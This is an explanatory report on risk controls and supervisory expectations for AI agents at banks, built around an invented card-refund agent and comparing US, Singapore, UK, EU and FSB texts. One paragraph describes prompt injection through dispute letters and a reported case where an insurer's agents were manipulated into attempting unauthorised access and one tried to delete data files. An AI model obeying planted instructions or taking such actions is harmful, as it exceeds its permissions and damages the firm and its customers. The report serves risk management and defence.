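# Mapping risk controls for AI agents onto supervisory frameworks and second-line assurance

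## AI agents, internal controls and the three lines of defence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, for example by sending a payment. Banks, insurers and other firms that answer to a public supervisor have begun to give agents work that staff used to do. These firms must be able to show the supervisor and their own boards that this work is under control. Mapping risk controls means linking each risk to the measures that contain it, the people who own and test those measures, and the relevant supervisory texts. In second-line assurance, people who do not run the agent gather evidence on whether the measures work. Most of the vocabulary for mapping and assurance is older than AI agents, and some of it needs adjusting.

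### What an agent is

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, found no consensus on a definition of an AI agent. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) adds that an agent's actions "invoke other systems and change their state", which is the feature that matters most for risk. For example, an agent may change a record or a bank balance.

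Most current agents have a large language model at their centre, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. The builder adds written instructions, a memory and a set of tools, such as a database search or a payment function. Ordinary software, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the harness, connects these parts and runs a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. The model proposes each use of a tool, and the harness executes it and returns the result.

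IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to act, which depends on its instructions and how much people are involved. A firm can change one without changing the other. For example, an agent that is allowed to search every file but write to none has a small action-space but can still have considerable autonomy.

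### An invented example: the card-refund agent

An imaginary bank uses an AI agent to handle 20,000 card disputes a month. The agent runs on a supplier's model. It reads each case, looks up the customer's transactions, pays refunds of up to $200 itself and passes larger ones to staff.

That is roughly one dispute every two minutes, day and night. If every dispute ended in one refund at the limit, the agent would pay out $4 million a month. The true figure would be lower, but the agent could not refund more than $4 million a month as long as the limit holds and no dispute gets a second refund.

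### Why a score is easier to control

Banks' older models mostly return a number. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". For example, a fraud model scores a card payment, and a person or a fixed rule then decides whether to block it. A bad score does damage only through that decision, so the bank has an obvious place to put a check.

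With an agent, that place can disappear. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, draws the same contrast in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It says that older machine learning makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, whereas agents plan and execute complex goals independently. JPMorganChase, the US bank, wrote in its July 2026 response to the document that agents may shift certain risks "from bounded model outputs toward execution-time governance". In other words, the bank has to control what the system does while it runs, as well as what it returns.

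One reason is that agents work in several steps and errors compound, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a three-step task succeeds 97% of the time and a ten-step task about 90%. With three steps at that rate, the refund agent would mishandle nearly 600 disputes a month. Real steps are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. An agent that misreads the merchant's name will look up the wrong transaction and refund the wrong amount, even if it carries out every later step correctly, but a later step sometimes exposes an earlier error.

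Tools give an AI agent more ways to go wrong, and outsiders can exploit them. For example, a customer can plant instructions in a dispute letter that the model then follows, an attack called prompt injection. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found, during testing, that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

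An agent may also act differently on the same input. Language models usually choose each word at random, weighted by probability, so a second run of the same dispute can take a different course. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable. If the agent mishandles a certain kind of case one time in fifty, a single trial has a 98% chance of missing the fault, and fifty trials still have a 36% chance of missing it.

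Speed is also a problem, because a refund has left the bank before anyone reads the reasoning behind it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI auditors, holds that meaningful oversight of each decision is impossible when an agent acts at machine speed. That is too strong for the refund agent, since the bank could pay staff to review every case. At five minutes each, 20,000 disputes a month would take about 1,670 hours, the work of ten or eleven full-time staff. But the bank would then lose much of the reason for having an agent, and the reviewers might not help much. IMDA warns that people who must watch agents continuously tire of alerts and come to trust the machine too readily.

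IMDA calls the underlying hazards familiar, since agents are software built on language models and inherit the weaknesses of both. More sophisticated systems are not necessarily riskier. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for its examiners that calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The OCC observed that a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

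### Controls, and the risk that remains

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted event. Its control objective is a testable statement of the result it is meant to secure. For the refund agent, one control objective is that no refund above $200 leaves the bank without staff approval.

Preventive controls stop problems before they happen. For example, the payment system can reject any refund above $200 that lacks staff approval. This is a runtime check, an automatic test of a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Detective controls find problems afterwards. Staff might re-examine a sample of yesterday's refunds, or an alarm might go off because one merchant's refunds have tripled overnight. Corrective controls limit or repair the damage. The bank can recover a wrong refund, or suspend the agent's access to the payment function until someone has found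 the fault. Some controls do two of these jobs. For example, a circuit breaker, which JPMorganChase includes among its practices for agents, typically combines an alarm with an automatic stop.

Firms need more than one type of control because agents go wrong in different ways. IMDA distinguishes erroneous actions, which are incorrect, from unauthorised ones, which fall outside the agent's permitted scope. A $900 refund without approval is unauthorised, and the payment limit stops it. A $90 refund for a purchase the customer really made is erroneous but within the limit, so the bank will find it only by comparing the refund with the facts of the case.

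A control can fail in its design or in its operation. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if it worked as described. Operating effectiveness is whether it did work as described over a stated period. Suppose the payment system checks each payment against a $200 limit but does not add up payments on the same dispute. The agent could then settle a $360 dispute with two refunds of $180. The check would have worked as described both times, but its design would be defective. If a software update disabled a sound limit for three days in March, the failure would be in operation. A tester could find the design fault by reading the specification, but would need records from March to find the operating failure.

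Risk managers call the risk before controls inherent risk and the risk that remains after them residual risk. Suppose that, without controls, the refund agent would wrongly pay 1% of its disputes, at an average of $100. With 200 wrong refunds a month, the inherent loss is $20,000. If a runtime check stops half of them, $10,000 is still paid out each month. If staff then recover 30% of that, the residual loss is $7,000. This figure depends on the assumed shares of wrong refunds stopped and money recovered, so a firm that has not tested its controls does not know its residual risk, even if it reports an exact number. The calculation also omits harms other than wrong refunds, such as a leak of customer data.

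The Federal Reserve's guidance uses "inherent risk" in a narrower sense, for risk that comes from the model's own assumptions, complexity and input quality. The bank weighs this risk together with how much the model matters to the business. The guidance also warns that material risk can remain after rigorous validation.

### What supervisors do, and how far their texts bind

A financial supervisor is a public authority that checks that individual firms are sound and obey the law. Its examiners read a firm's records, interview its staff and test its processes. If they find serious faults, the authority can order changes or impose penalties. Supervisory expectations are what the authority says it looks for, and they may or may not be legally binding.

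Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports the OCC's view that a bank's underlying legal obligations stay the same when it uses AI. For example, if a cardholder has a legal right to a refund, the bank owes it whether a clerk or an AI agent handled the dispute.

The Federal Reserve states that its model risk guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank can therefore depart from the guidance, but it has to manage the risk in some other way.

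The OCC's November framework is written for bank examiners. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and says that nothing in it creates new expectations. Morrison Foerster advises that it still gives insight into what examiners may consider, and a prudent bank will probably read it as a preview of their questions. The FSB's practices are a voluntary "menu" for firms in any country, and firms that adopt them must still comply with local law.

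### Who runs, who questions, who audits

Most large financial firms divide risk work into three lines of defence. The first line runs the business and owns its risks. At the imaginary bank, this is the card-operations department, which runs the refund agent and operates most of its controls. The second line, risk and compliance staff, oversees the first and challenges its judgements. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two do their work properly and reports to the board. For models, the Federal Reserve says internal audit would evaluate whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, but would generally not repeat a validation. The scheme has critics, and agents create new difficulties for it.

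People in all three lines use four words loosely that are worth keeping apart.

JPMorganChase uses "oversight" to mean the mechanisms for monitoring an AI system, reviewing its actions and intervening. The bank distinguishes this from accountability, which means that an identifiable person owns the system and answers for it. For example, a team leader who watches the refund queue and can pause the agent exercises oversight.

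Challenge is critical questioning that can alter a decision. The Federal Reserve expects the people who do it to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. A risk officer who asks why the refund limit is $200 rather than $100, and who can get it lowered if the answer is poor, meets that test. The question does not count as challenge if the card department is free to ignore it.

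Validation tests whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validators examine the model's design and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. For the refund agent, a validator might give it disputes that experienced staff have already settled and check whether it reaches the same results.

Assurance is a reasoned, evidence-based statement about whether controls work, made by someone other than the control's operator. The OCC describes the purpose of assurance as evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". Assurance and validation can produce very different results. For example, an agent that settles 99% of disputes correctly may pass validation in a month when its payment limit is switched off and nobody has noticed.

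Much of this language comes from model risk management, which banks use to limit losses from relying on a wrong model or using a sound one for a purpose it does not suit. Banks list their quantitative models, document how each one works, have sufficiently independent people validate it, generally before first use, and monitor its performance afterwards. The founding text in the United States is SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued on 4 April 2011; the OCC's counterpart was Bulletin 2011-12 (OCC, 2026). New guidance replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, but it does not cover agents.

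The imaginary bank has a well-tried method for models that return estimates, but its agent pays out money. The bank did not build the model inside the agent, and the supplier may not let it see the code or the training data. An update by the supplier could change the agent's behaviour from one day to the next, so a clean record for October is weak evidence about November. Staff cannot sensibly reread 20,000 disputes a month. Even so, the bank must be able to show a supervisor and its own board that the agent stays within its limits.

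## What financial supervisors expect of firms that use AI agents

The imaginary bank must show different things depending on where it operates. In the United States, regulators removed agents from their main guidance on models in April 2026, and in November one of them gave its examiners a separate framework for AI. Singapore has issued guidelines that cover agents and take effect in two stages from October 2027. The United Kingdom applies rules that predate agents. The European Union has binding laws that cover some uses of agents but not others. None of these authorities prescribes a set of controls for an agent that pays refunds, so the bank has to work out many of them itself.

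### The US guidance that leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued new guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve published it as letter SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC withdrew the 2011 guidance, its handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it.

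In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add in the same footnote that a bank should still choose suitable controls for anything the guidance leaves out, and that its existing risk management practices should guide the choice.

The bank therefore still has to decide what controls the refund agent needs, and it cannot answer an examiner's question about the agent by saying that the guidance does not apply. Its decision should follow from how it manages its other risks. For example, if it requires two people to approve any new system that can make payments, it would need a good reason to exempt the agent. The agencies do not specify which controls would be enough.

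The exclusion also applies only to the agent itself, not to other models it uses. Suppose the refund agent uses a score from the bank's older fraud model before it pays. That score is a quantitative estimate from a model that is neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance still covers the model. The bank validated the model to help staff decide which payments to block, but the agent uses the score to decide whom to refund. When a bank extends a model beyond its original use, as this bank has done, the agencies advise it to consider extra analysis and review the existing controls.

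A bank can still use the guidance as a pattern for agents, and parts of it carry over easily. The bank can check a sample of refunds against what the merchants later proved, just as validators compare a model's outputs with outcomes. Judging whether the design is sound is harder, because the supplier may disclose little about its model. The agencies accept that comparing a model with others is sometimes more practical than studying its theory, so the bank could run the same disputes through a rival supplier's model and investigate the differences.

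Model risk management fits the refund agent worst on timing, because a supplier can update the agent's model long after the bank has validated it. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC has since addressed this by saying that some principles of model risk management may be instructive for generative and agentic systems, but that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work to how fast a system changes and how much it depends on a supplier.

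The new guidance also assigns no tasks to a bank's board of directors, whereas the 2011 guidance made the board and senior management responsible for governing model risk. In April the agencies planned to issue a request for information (a public call for comments) "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents.

### What the OCC tells its examiners to consider

The OCC moved first on its own, issuing Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. Its framework helps examiners evaluate AI in a bank's ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments and customer service.

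"Super intelligence" in the framework's title has a broader meaning than "superintelligence" usually has among AI researchers, who reserve it for systems far more capable than people. Following a presidential executive order, the OCC applies the term to everything that US law already called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so even a simple chatbot counts. The April guidance still governs older kinds of model, so the framework matters mainly for generative AI and agents.

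The OCC groups sixteen components into six pillars. One component concerns human review. "Human-in-the-loop" means a person approves an action before it takes effect, and "human-on-the-loop" means a person watches the agent work and can step in. The questions in the right-hand column below are illustrations for the refund agent, not the OCC's.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the refund agent |
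|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it refund cash withdrawals, or only card purchases? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What would a weekend of wrong refunds cost, and could the bank recover the money? |
| Control | Human review, in and on the loop; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management | What stops a $900 refund that nobody approved? |
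| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human review, in and on the loop; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who watches the agent, and which executive answers for it? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who handles 20,000 disputes a month if the bank has to switch the agent off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What proves that the payment limit worked throughout March? |

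Human review and cybersecurity each appear twice. The OCC puts supplier risk under assurance rather than control. This suits the refund agent because the bank cannot control how the supplier trains its model but can ask for evidence about the result.

Several components go further than a bank's usual checks on software. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, performance monitoring covers both average results and rare events that could cause material harm. A refund agent with a 99% monthly success rate could still refund the same fraud ring 150 times in one night. Under data governance, a bank may consider the data an AI system creates, such as its prompts and logs, as well as the data it receives. The refund agent's logs, for example, would contain customers' purchases.

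Operational resilience extends to outside AI agents that use the bank's channels. A customer's agent, for example, could file hundreds of disputes in an hour, and the bank would need a plan for handling them even though its own agent didn't cause them. Under cybersecurity, a bank may treat each permission it gives an agent as part of the attack surface, the places where an intruder could get in or do harm.

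The OCC says its framework sets no new expectations, and it mostly uses "may" and "could" instead of commands. For example, a bank "may" document and test how it would suspend an agent, and the intensity of its controls "could" increase with the consequences of a failure. The framework also includes an optional sample method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Examiners should fit their work to the bank's size and complexity and to the stakes of each use, and Newsroom America reports that this applies to community banks too.

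An examiner therefore could not object to the refund agent's controls merely because they departed from the framework. But the framework shapes what an examiner asks for, and the examiner may discover an unsafe practice from the firm's answers.

### Why the OCC does not treat AI as a separate risk

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a risk category of its own. It reasons that AI introduces, amplifies or changes risks that banks already classify, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. The OCC says a bank should use its existing risk framework to identify, measure, monitor and control those risks, including AI's contribution to them.

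A mistaken payment by the refund agent is an operational loss, and refusing a legally required refund is a compliance failure. The people who already handle those risks know the relevant law and can tell a serious loss from a trivial one. A new department for AI risk would have to learn all this, and the existing departments might conclude that the agent was no longer their concern.

The drawback is that one agent's failures end up in several reports. Suppose that in one month the refund agent causes $20,000 of wrong payments, wrongly refuses 30 refunds and sends one customer's statement to another customer. The operational risk, compliance and privacy reports would each show a small problem, but none would show that the same agent caused all three. The OCC says its framework may help banks trace how AI affects several risk categories, but it does not require banks to add up their AI risk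 across those categories. A list of incidents sorted by agent would solve most of this problem without requiring a new risk category.

The same reasoning applies to risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk a board is willing to accept. The OCC does not require a separate appetite for AI, but according to Morrison Foerster, the board and senior management "may establish an SI risk appetite" as part of governance. A board could instead set a limit on wrong refunds within its existing appetite for operational losses, and that limit would apply to the agent just as effectively.

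A wider change in US supervision also affects how hard examiners will press these points. On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The agencies contrasted these risks with concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

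The refund agent's residual loss of $7,000 a month is not material to a bank with $30 billion in assets, so supervisors may criticize incomplete paperwork about the agent less than they once would have. The bank still needs records of its tests to know whether the true loss is $7,000 or $700,000 a month.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's regulatory database entry on the Guidelines lists AI agents among those forms. They also apply on a group basis, so a Singapore banking group would be unwise to leave out an agent that a subsidiary runs.

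MAS guidelines are not law. A firm that departs from them commits no offence, but MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses the firm's risk. The guidelines still carry more weight than the OCC's framework, because MAS describes them as its supervisory expectations, while the OCC expressly says that its framework does not set supervisory expectations.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) gives the main expectations. Firms should strengthen oversight of AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage those risks throughout each system's life, and manage the risks of third-party AI. These measures should be in proportion to the risk, so a firm that uses AI only to summarise meetings can do much less than one whose agents move money.

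The board and senior management have to provide the oversight. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that this includes setting a clear risk appetite, along with management frameworks, policies and procedures. At the imaginary bank, the directors would need to have decided how much the bank is willing to lose through automated refunds and who must tell them when losses exceed that amount, but they would not need to know how the agent looks up a transaction.

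Under the draft that MAS published for consultation in November 2025, a firm would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and assess how material the risk of each use is. The assessment would consider the impact of a failure, the complexity of the AI and the firm's reliance on it. The refund agent would score fairly high for reliance because it pays refunds of up to $200 without human approval. The impact of a failure would depend largely on how well the payment limit works.

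MAS holds firms accountable for the AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). If a supplier's update makes the refund agent refuse valid claims, the bank can complain to the supplier, but the bank is still accountable to MAS.

Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines, on oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, on AI life cycle controls and the firm's capabilities. In the 2025 draft, the inventory and materiality assessment were part of the risk management systems, so a firm following that order would list its agents and rate their materiality first, and complete their detailed controls later.

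This order is sensible for a firm with hundreds of AI systems, because it has to know what systems it has before it can decide which ones need strict controls. But a bank would be reckless to wait until the guidelines' 2028 date to control an agent that already pays refunds, because a missing payment limit could lose it money tomorrow.

MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what additional guidance for agents would be useful. Firms can already use a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026, written with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. Its main component is a handbook for putting AI risk management into practice. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) reported in July that MAS had also worked with the industry on safeguards for agents. *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* (Tan, 2026)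 reports that the new institute started operations in November and will develop good practices for deploying agents.

### The United Kingdom and personal accountability

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large British banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises their conduct towards customers and in markets.

The PRA's main text on models is Supervisory Statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA sets out five principles:

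1. Identify models and classify them by risk.
2. Govern model risk, with a role for the board.
3. Develop, implement and use models soundly.
4. Validate models independently.
5. Use mitigants, such as restrictions on a model's use, where a model has weaknesses.

SS1/23 does not mention AI agents, but it fits them better than the US guidance does. The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, while the US definition requires quantitative estimates. A language model that reads a dispute letter and concludes "the customer did not make this purchase" could therefore count as a model under the PRA's definition. The fifth principle also fits the refund agent, since a $200 limit is a restriction on use. The principles cover less of what happens after the model reaches its conclusion. A validator could find the language model accurate without testing whether the payment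 system rejects a second refund on the same dispute.

The FCA relies on rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses, and said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI. One of these rules is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If the refund agent refused valid claims more often when customers wrote poor English, the FCA could object under the Duty, because the bank has to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others.

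Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime also makes individuals answerable. A firm must give each of its most senior people a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally, provided it shows that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

If the refund agent had been refusing valid claims for three months, the executive in charge of card operations would want to show that somebody tested the agent before launch, and that they received reports on refusals and acted on them. Saying that the model made the decision would not help. The regime also covers the control functions, since the chief risk officer and the heads of compliance and internal audit at a large bank are normally senior managers themselves. A risk officer who approved the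 agent without looking at the evidence would therefore take a personal risk.

"Reasonable steps" has no settled meaning for AI agents. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for a wait-and-see approach to AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need.

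### Binding law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds firms directly. It sorts uses of AI by risk, and most of its duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include assessing people's creditworthiness and the risk assessment and pricing of life and health insurance. The list of high-risk uses does not mention card refunds, and the entry on creditworthiness expressly excludes financial fraud detection. The refund agent would therefore probably not be subject to the high-risk duties even though it moves money, while an agent that only recommended whom to give a credit card could be.

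The EU AI Act does not use the term "AI agent", but its definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy, so agents are not exempt. A firm that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" and must follow the supplier's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor how the system works. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. For credit scoring and life and health insurance, it must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. Banks can meet some of these duties, including monitoring, through the internal governance that financial law already requires.

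A bank that builds its own agent may have heavier duties. If it repurposes a general-purpose AI system for credit scoring, it can count as the "provider" of a high-risk system under the Act, possibly even if it only bought a language model and wrote a few pages of instructions. Providers must run a risk management system, prepare technical documentation and have the system assessed for conformity with the Act.

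The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that firms need in order to comply were not ready.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, may matter more for the refund agent. It covers the information technology of almost all EU financial firms. It does not mention AI, but it covers the agent as software and the supplier's model as a digital service the bank uses. The bank must manage the risks of both, keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, and report major incidents to its supervisor. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the bank must also test it at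 least once a year and have a plan for leaving the supplier.

DORA is also unusual in writing the three lines of defence into law. All but the smallest firms must give responsibility for technology risk to an appropriately independent control function. They must also keep technology risk management, control functions and internal audit separate, following the three lines or a similar model. The board, which DORA calls the management body, is ultimately responsible for technology risk, and its members must keep their knowledge of the subject up to date.

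DORA contains no test of whether an AI agent makes good decisions. A refund agent could pay the wrong customers and still meet most of DORA's requirements if it is always available, resists intruders and never loses a record.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The FSB put its sound practices out for comment in June 2026 and has since published a final report. It has no power over individual firms but influences them through its members, which include central banks, finance ministries and supervisors that can write a practice into their own expectations. Because the FSB explicitly discusses agents, a bank with branches in New York, London and Singapore could use its practices as a common starting list and then add each country's requirements.

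### The texts side by side

| Text | Legal force | Names agents? | Asks of control functions | Asks of the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve) | Guidance, not enforceable | Yes, to exclude them | For models in scope: validation, effective challenge and an audit of practices. For agents: only that the bank's own practices guide its controls | Nothing specific |
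| US framework for examiners, Bulletin 2026-54 (OCC) | None for banks | Yes | Topics for examiners, including testing and independent challenge | May set an AI risk appetite and receive information on material uses |
| MAS Guidelines, Singapore | Supervisory expectations from October 2027 and October 2028 | Yes | Manage AI risks across the life cycle, including AI from third parties | Oversee AI risks, with clear accountabilities and risk appetite |
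| PRA SS1/23, UK | Supervisory expectations since May 2024 | No | Validate models independently; audit the framework | Approve the model risk framework and set the appetite |
| Consumer Duty and senior managers regime, UK | Binding | No | Monitor customer outcomes; heads of control functions answer personally | Oversee outcomes; directors in senior manager roles answer personally |
| AI Act, EU | Binding; high-risk duties for credit scoring from December 2027 | No, but its definition can include them | Competent human oversight, monitoring and logs for high-risk uses | Nothing specific |
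| DORA, EU | Binding since January 2025 | No | An independent control function for technology risk; separate audit | Bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk |
| FSB sound practices | Voluntary | Yes | Practices to choose from | Practices to choose from |

Only non-binding texts mention AI agents by name. A bank that read only documents with "agentic" in the title would therefore miss the binding laws under which it is most likely to be fined.

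### Do agents need rules of their own?

Regulators, bankers and politicians disagree about whether these texts are enough. The OCC favours a technology-neutral approach, in which a bank must act safely and lawfully whether it uses clerks or agents. A customer who doesn't receive a refund they are owed suffers the same loss either way, and a rule written for agents could encourage banks to argue about what counts as an agent. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, took a similar view of EU law in November 2025. It compared the AI Act with banking and payments legislation and found no significant contradictions.

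Supervisors can also do harm by stretching old rules to cover new technology. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, argues that SR 11-7 suited deterministic statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. The American Bankers Association, a trade body, welcomed the April guidance because it made room for responsible innovation.

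The same commentary argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit, but that removing it without a replacement is risky. Examiners will still question banks about their agents, and a bank that does not know what a good answer looks like may spend too much or too little on controls. Calling a document "guidance" also does not settle its legal status. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules.

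The OCC's November framework addresses part of this objection. A bank can now see which topics an examiner may raise, which it could not in April, but it still does not know what would satisfy the examiner. For example, the framework does not specify how many test cases an agent should pass, and a bank that asked would probably learn that the number depends on the use.

Some critics worry more about supervisors' powers than about the rules. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct the oversight that AI-enabled risks require. If that concern is right, a new rule for agents would achieve little, since examiners would hesitate to enforce it.

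Much of the dispute is easier to resolve if duties are separated from methods. The imaginary bank must already pay the refunds it owes, protect customers' data and answer for its suppliers, so a law that repeated these duties for agents would add nothing. But it has no accepted method for deciding how large a change to the supplier's model should trigger new tests, or how quickly it should be able to stop the agent. Supervisors can publish guidance on such questions and revise it when the technology changes. A statute is slower to correct, as the EU found when it had to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties.

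The argument for new rules is better where no single firm can see the problem. Suppose ten banks like the imaginary one use the same supplier, and an update causes each agent to wrongly pay another 1% of disputes. Each bank would see 200 extra wrong refunds a month, worth $20,000, and might blame a busy season. Together they would lose $200,000 a month to one fault. The common cause would be hard to find without seeing all ten banks' figures, and losses of that size would probably not count as major incidents under DORA. A duty to report agents' failures in a common form, naming the supplier and model version, would help. It could be added to existing incident reporting without a separate body of law for agents.

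MAS applies general guidelines to AI agents and will ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need. By then, firms should have more experience with agents, including some failures. But agents will handle customers' money for a year or more before any extra guidance arrives, and until then customers will depend on the controls their bank has chosen.

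## Recording what an agent may do and rating its risk

A bank can control only the agents it knows about, so it needs an inventory that lists every agent in use, what each one may do and who is accountable for it. The law firm Baker McKenzie's note *Singapore* (2025) explains that the draft MAS guidelines would call for an inventory from firms with AI built into their business processes, and for at least basic policies from other firms.

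State regulators in the United States also want to see records. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how firms document its use, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

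### What an inventory entry contains

The OCC's framework for examiners, which does not bind banks, covers most of the fields an entry needs. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what an agent is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The inventory may link these boundaries to the agent's owner and origin, and to the plans for monitoring it and for carrying on without it. The refund agent's entry could look like this:

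| Field | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle retail customers' disputes over card purchases |
| Prohibited uses | Cash withdrawals, business cards, any payment other than a refund |
| Owner | The head of card disputes, by name |
| Model and version | The supplier's exact version number, and the date of the last change to the agent's instructions |
| Tools | Read the case file, look up transactions, pay a refund, pass a case to staff |
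| Data | The disputing customer's letters and card transactions |
| Spending limit | $200 per dispute, counting every refund on it |
| Who can invoke it | The dispute queue only |
| Fallback | Staff settle disputes by hand |
| Risk tier | The tier, the reasons for it and the date |

Some of these fields are easy to fill in badly. The owner should be a person, and the question in the American Banker commentary is whether a bank could name one for every agent in its critical processes: "not the committee, not the function, the human". If a committee owns the refund agent, staff who notice many wrong refunds on a Saturday may not know who can agree to stop it. "Latest version" is a poor entry for the model, because the bank could not tell afterwards which model the agent was using when it paid a refund in March. "Staff settle disputes by hand" is true only if the bank can find the ten or eleven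 people it would need to handle 20,000 disputes a month.

Listing the prohibited uses helps people who want to reuse the agent, even when the list of permitted uses is complete. For example, a manager in business banking who sees the agent working well may want it for company cards. The manager can tell from the entry that the bank considered this use and ruled it out.

### Agents inside bought software

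A firm usually learns about a new system when somebody requests a budget, signs a contract or starts a project, but an agent can arrive without any of these. Suppose the supplier of a bank's existing customer-service software adds an agent that can close complaints and credit accounts. The price and contract stay the same, so when a team leader switches the feature on, nobody at the bank thinks of it as buying an agent, and nobody reports it. Staff can also bring in agents themselves, through browser extensions or personal accounts.

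MindForge, the industry consortium behind the handbook in MAS's toolkit, wants firms to evaluate AI-specific risks when they take on third-party products, according to the law firm Linklaters. That check would miss an agent added six years into a contract unless the bank repeats the check when the product changes. The bank can require suppliers to give notice before they add an agent and to leave it switched off until the bank approves it.

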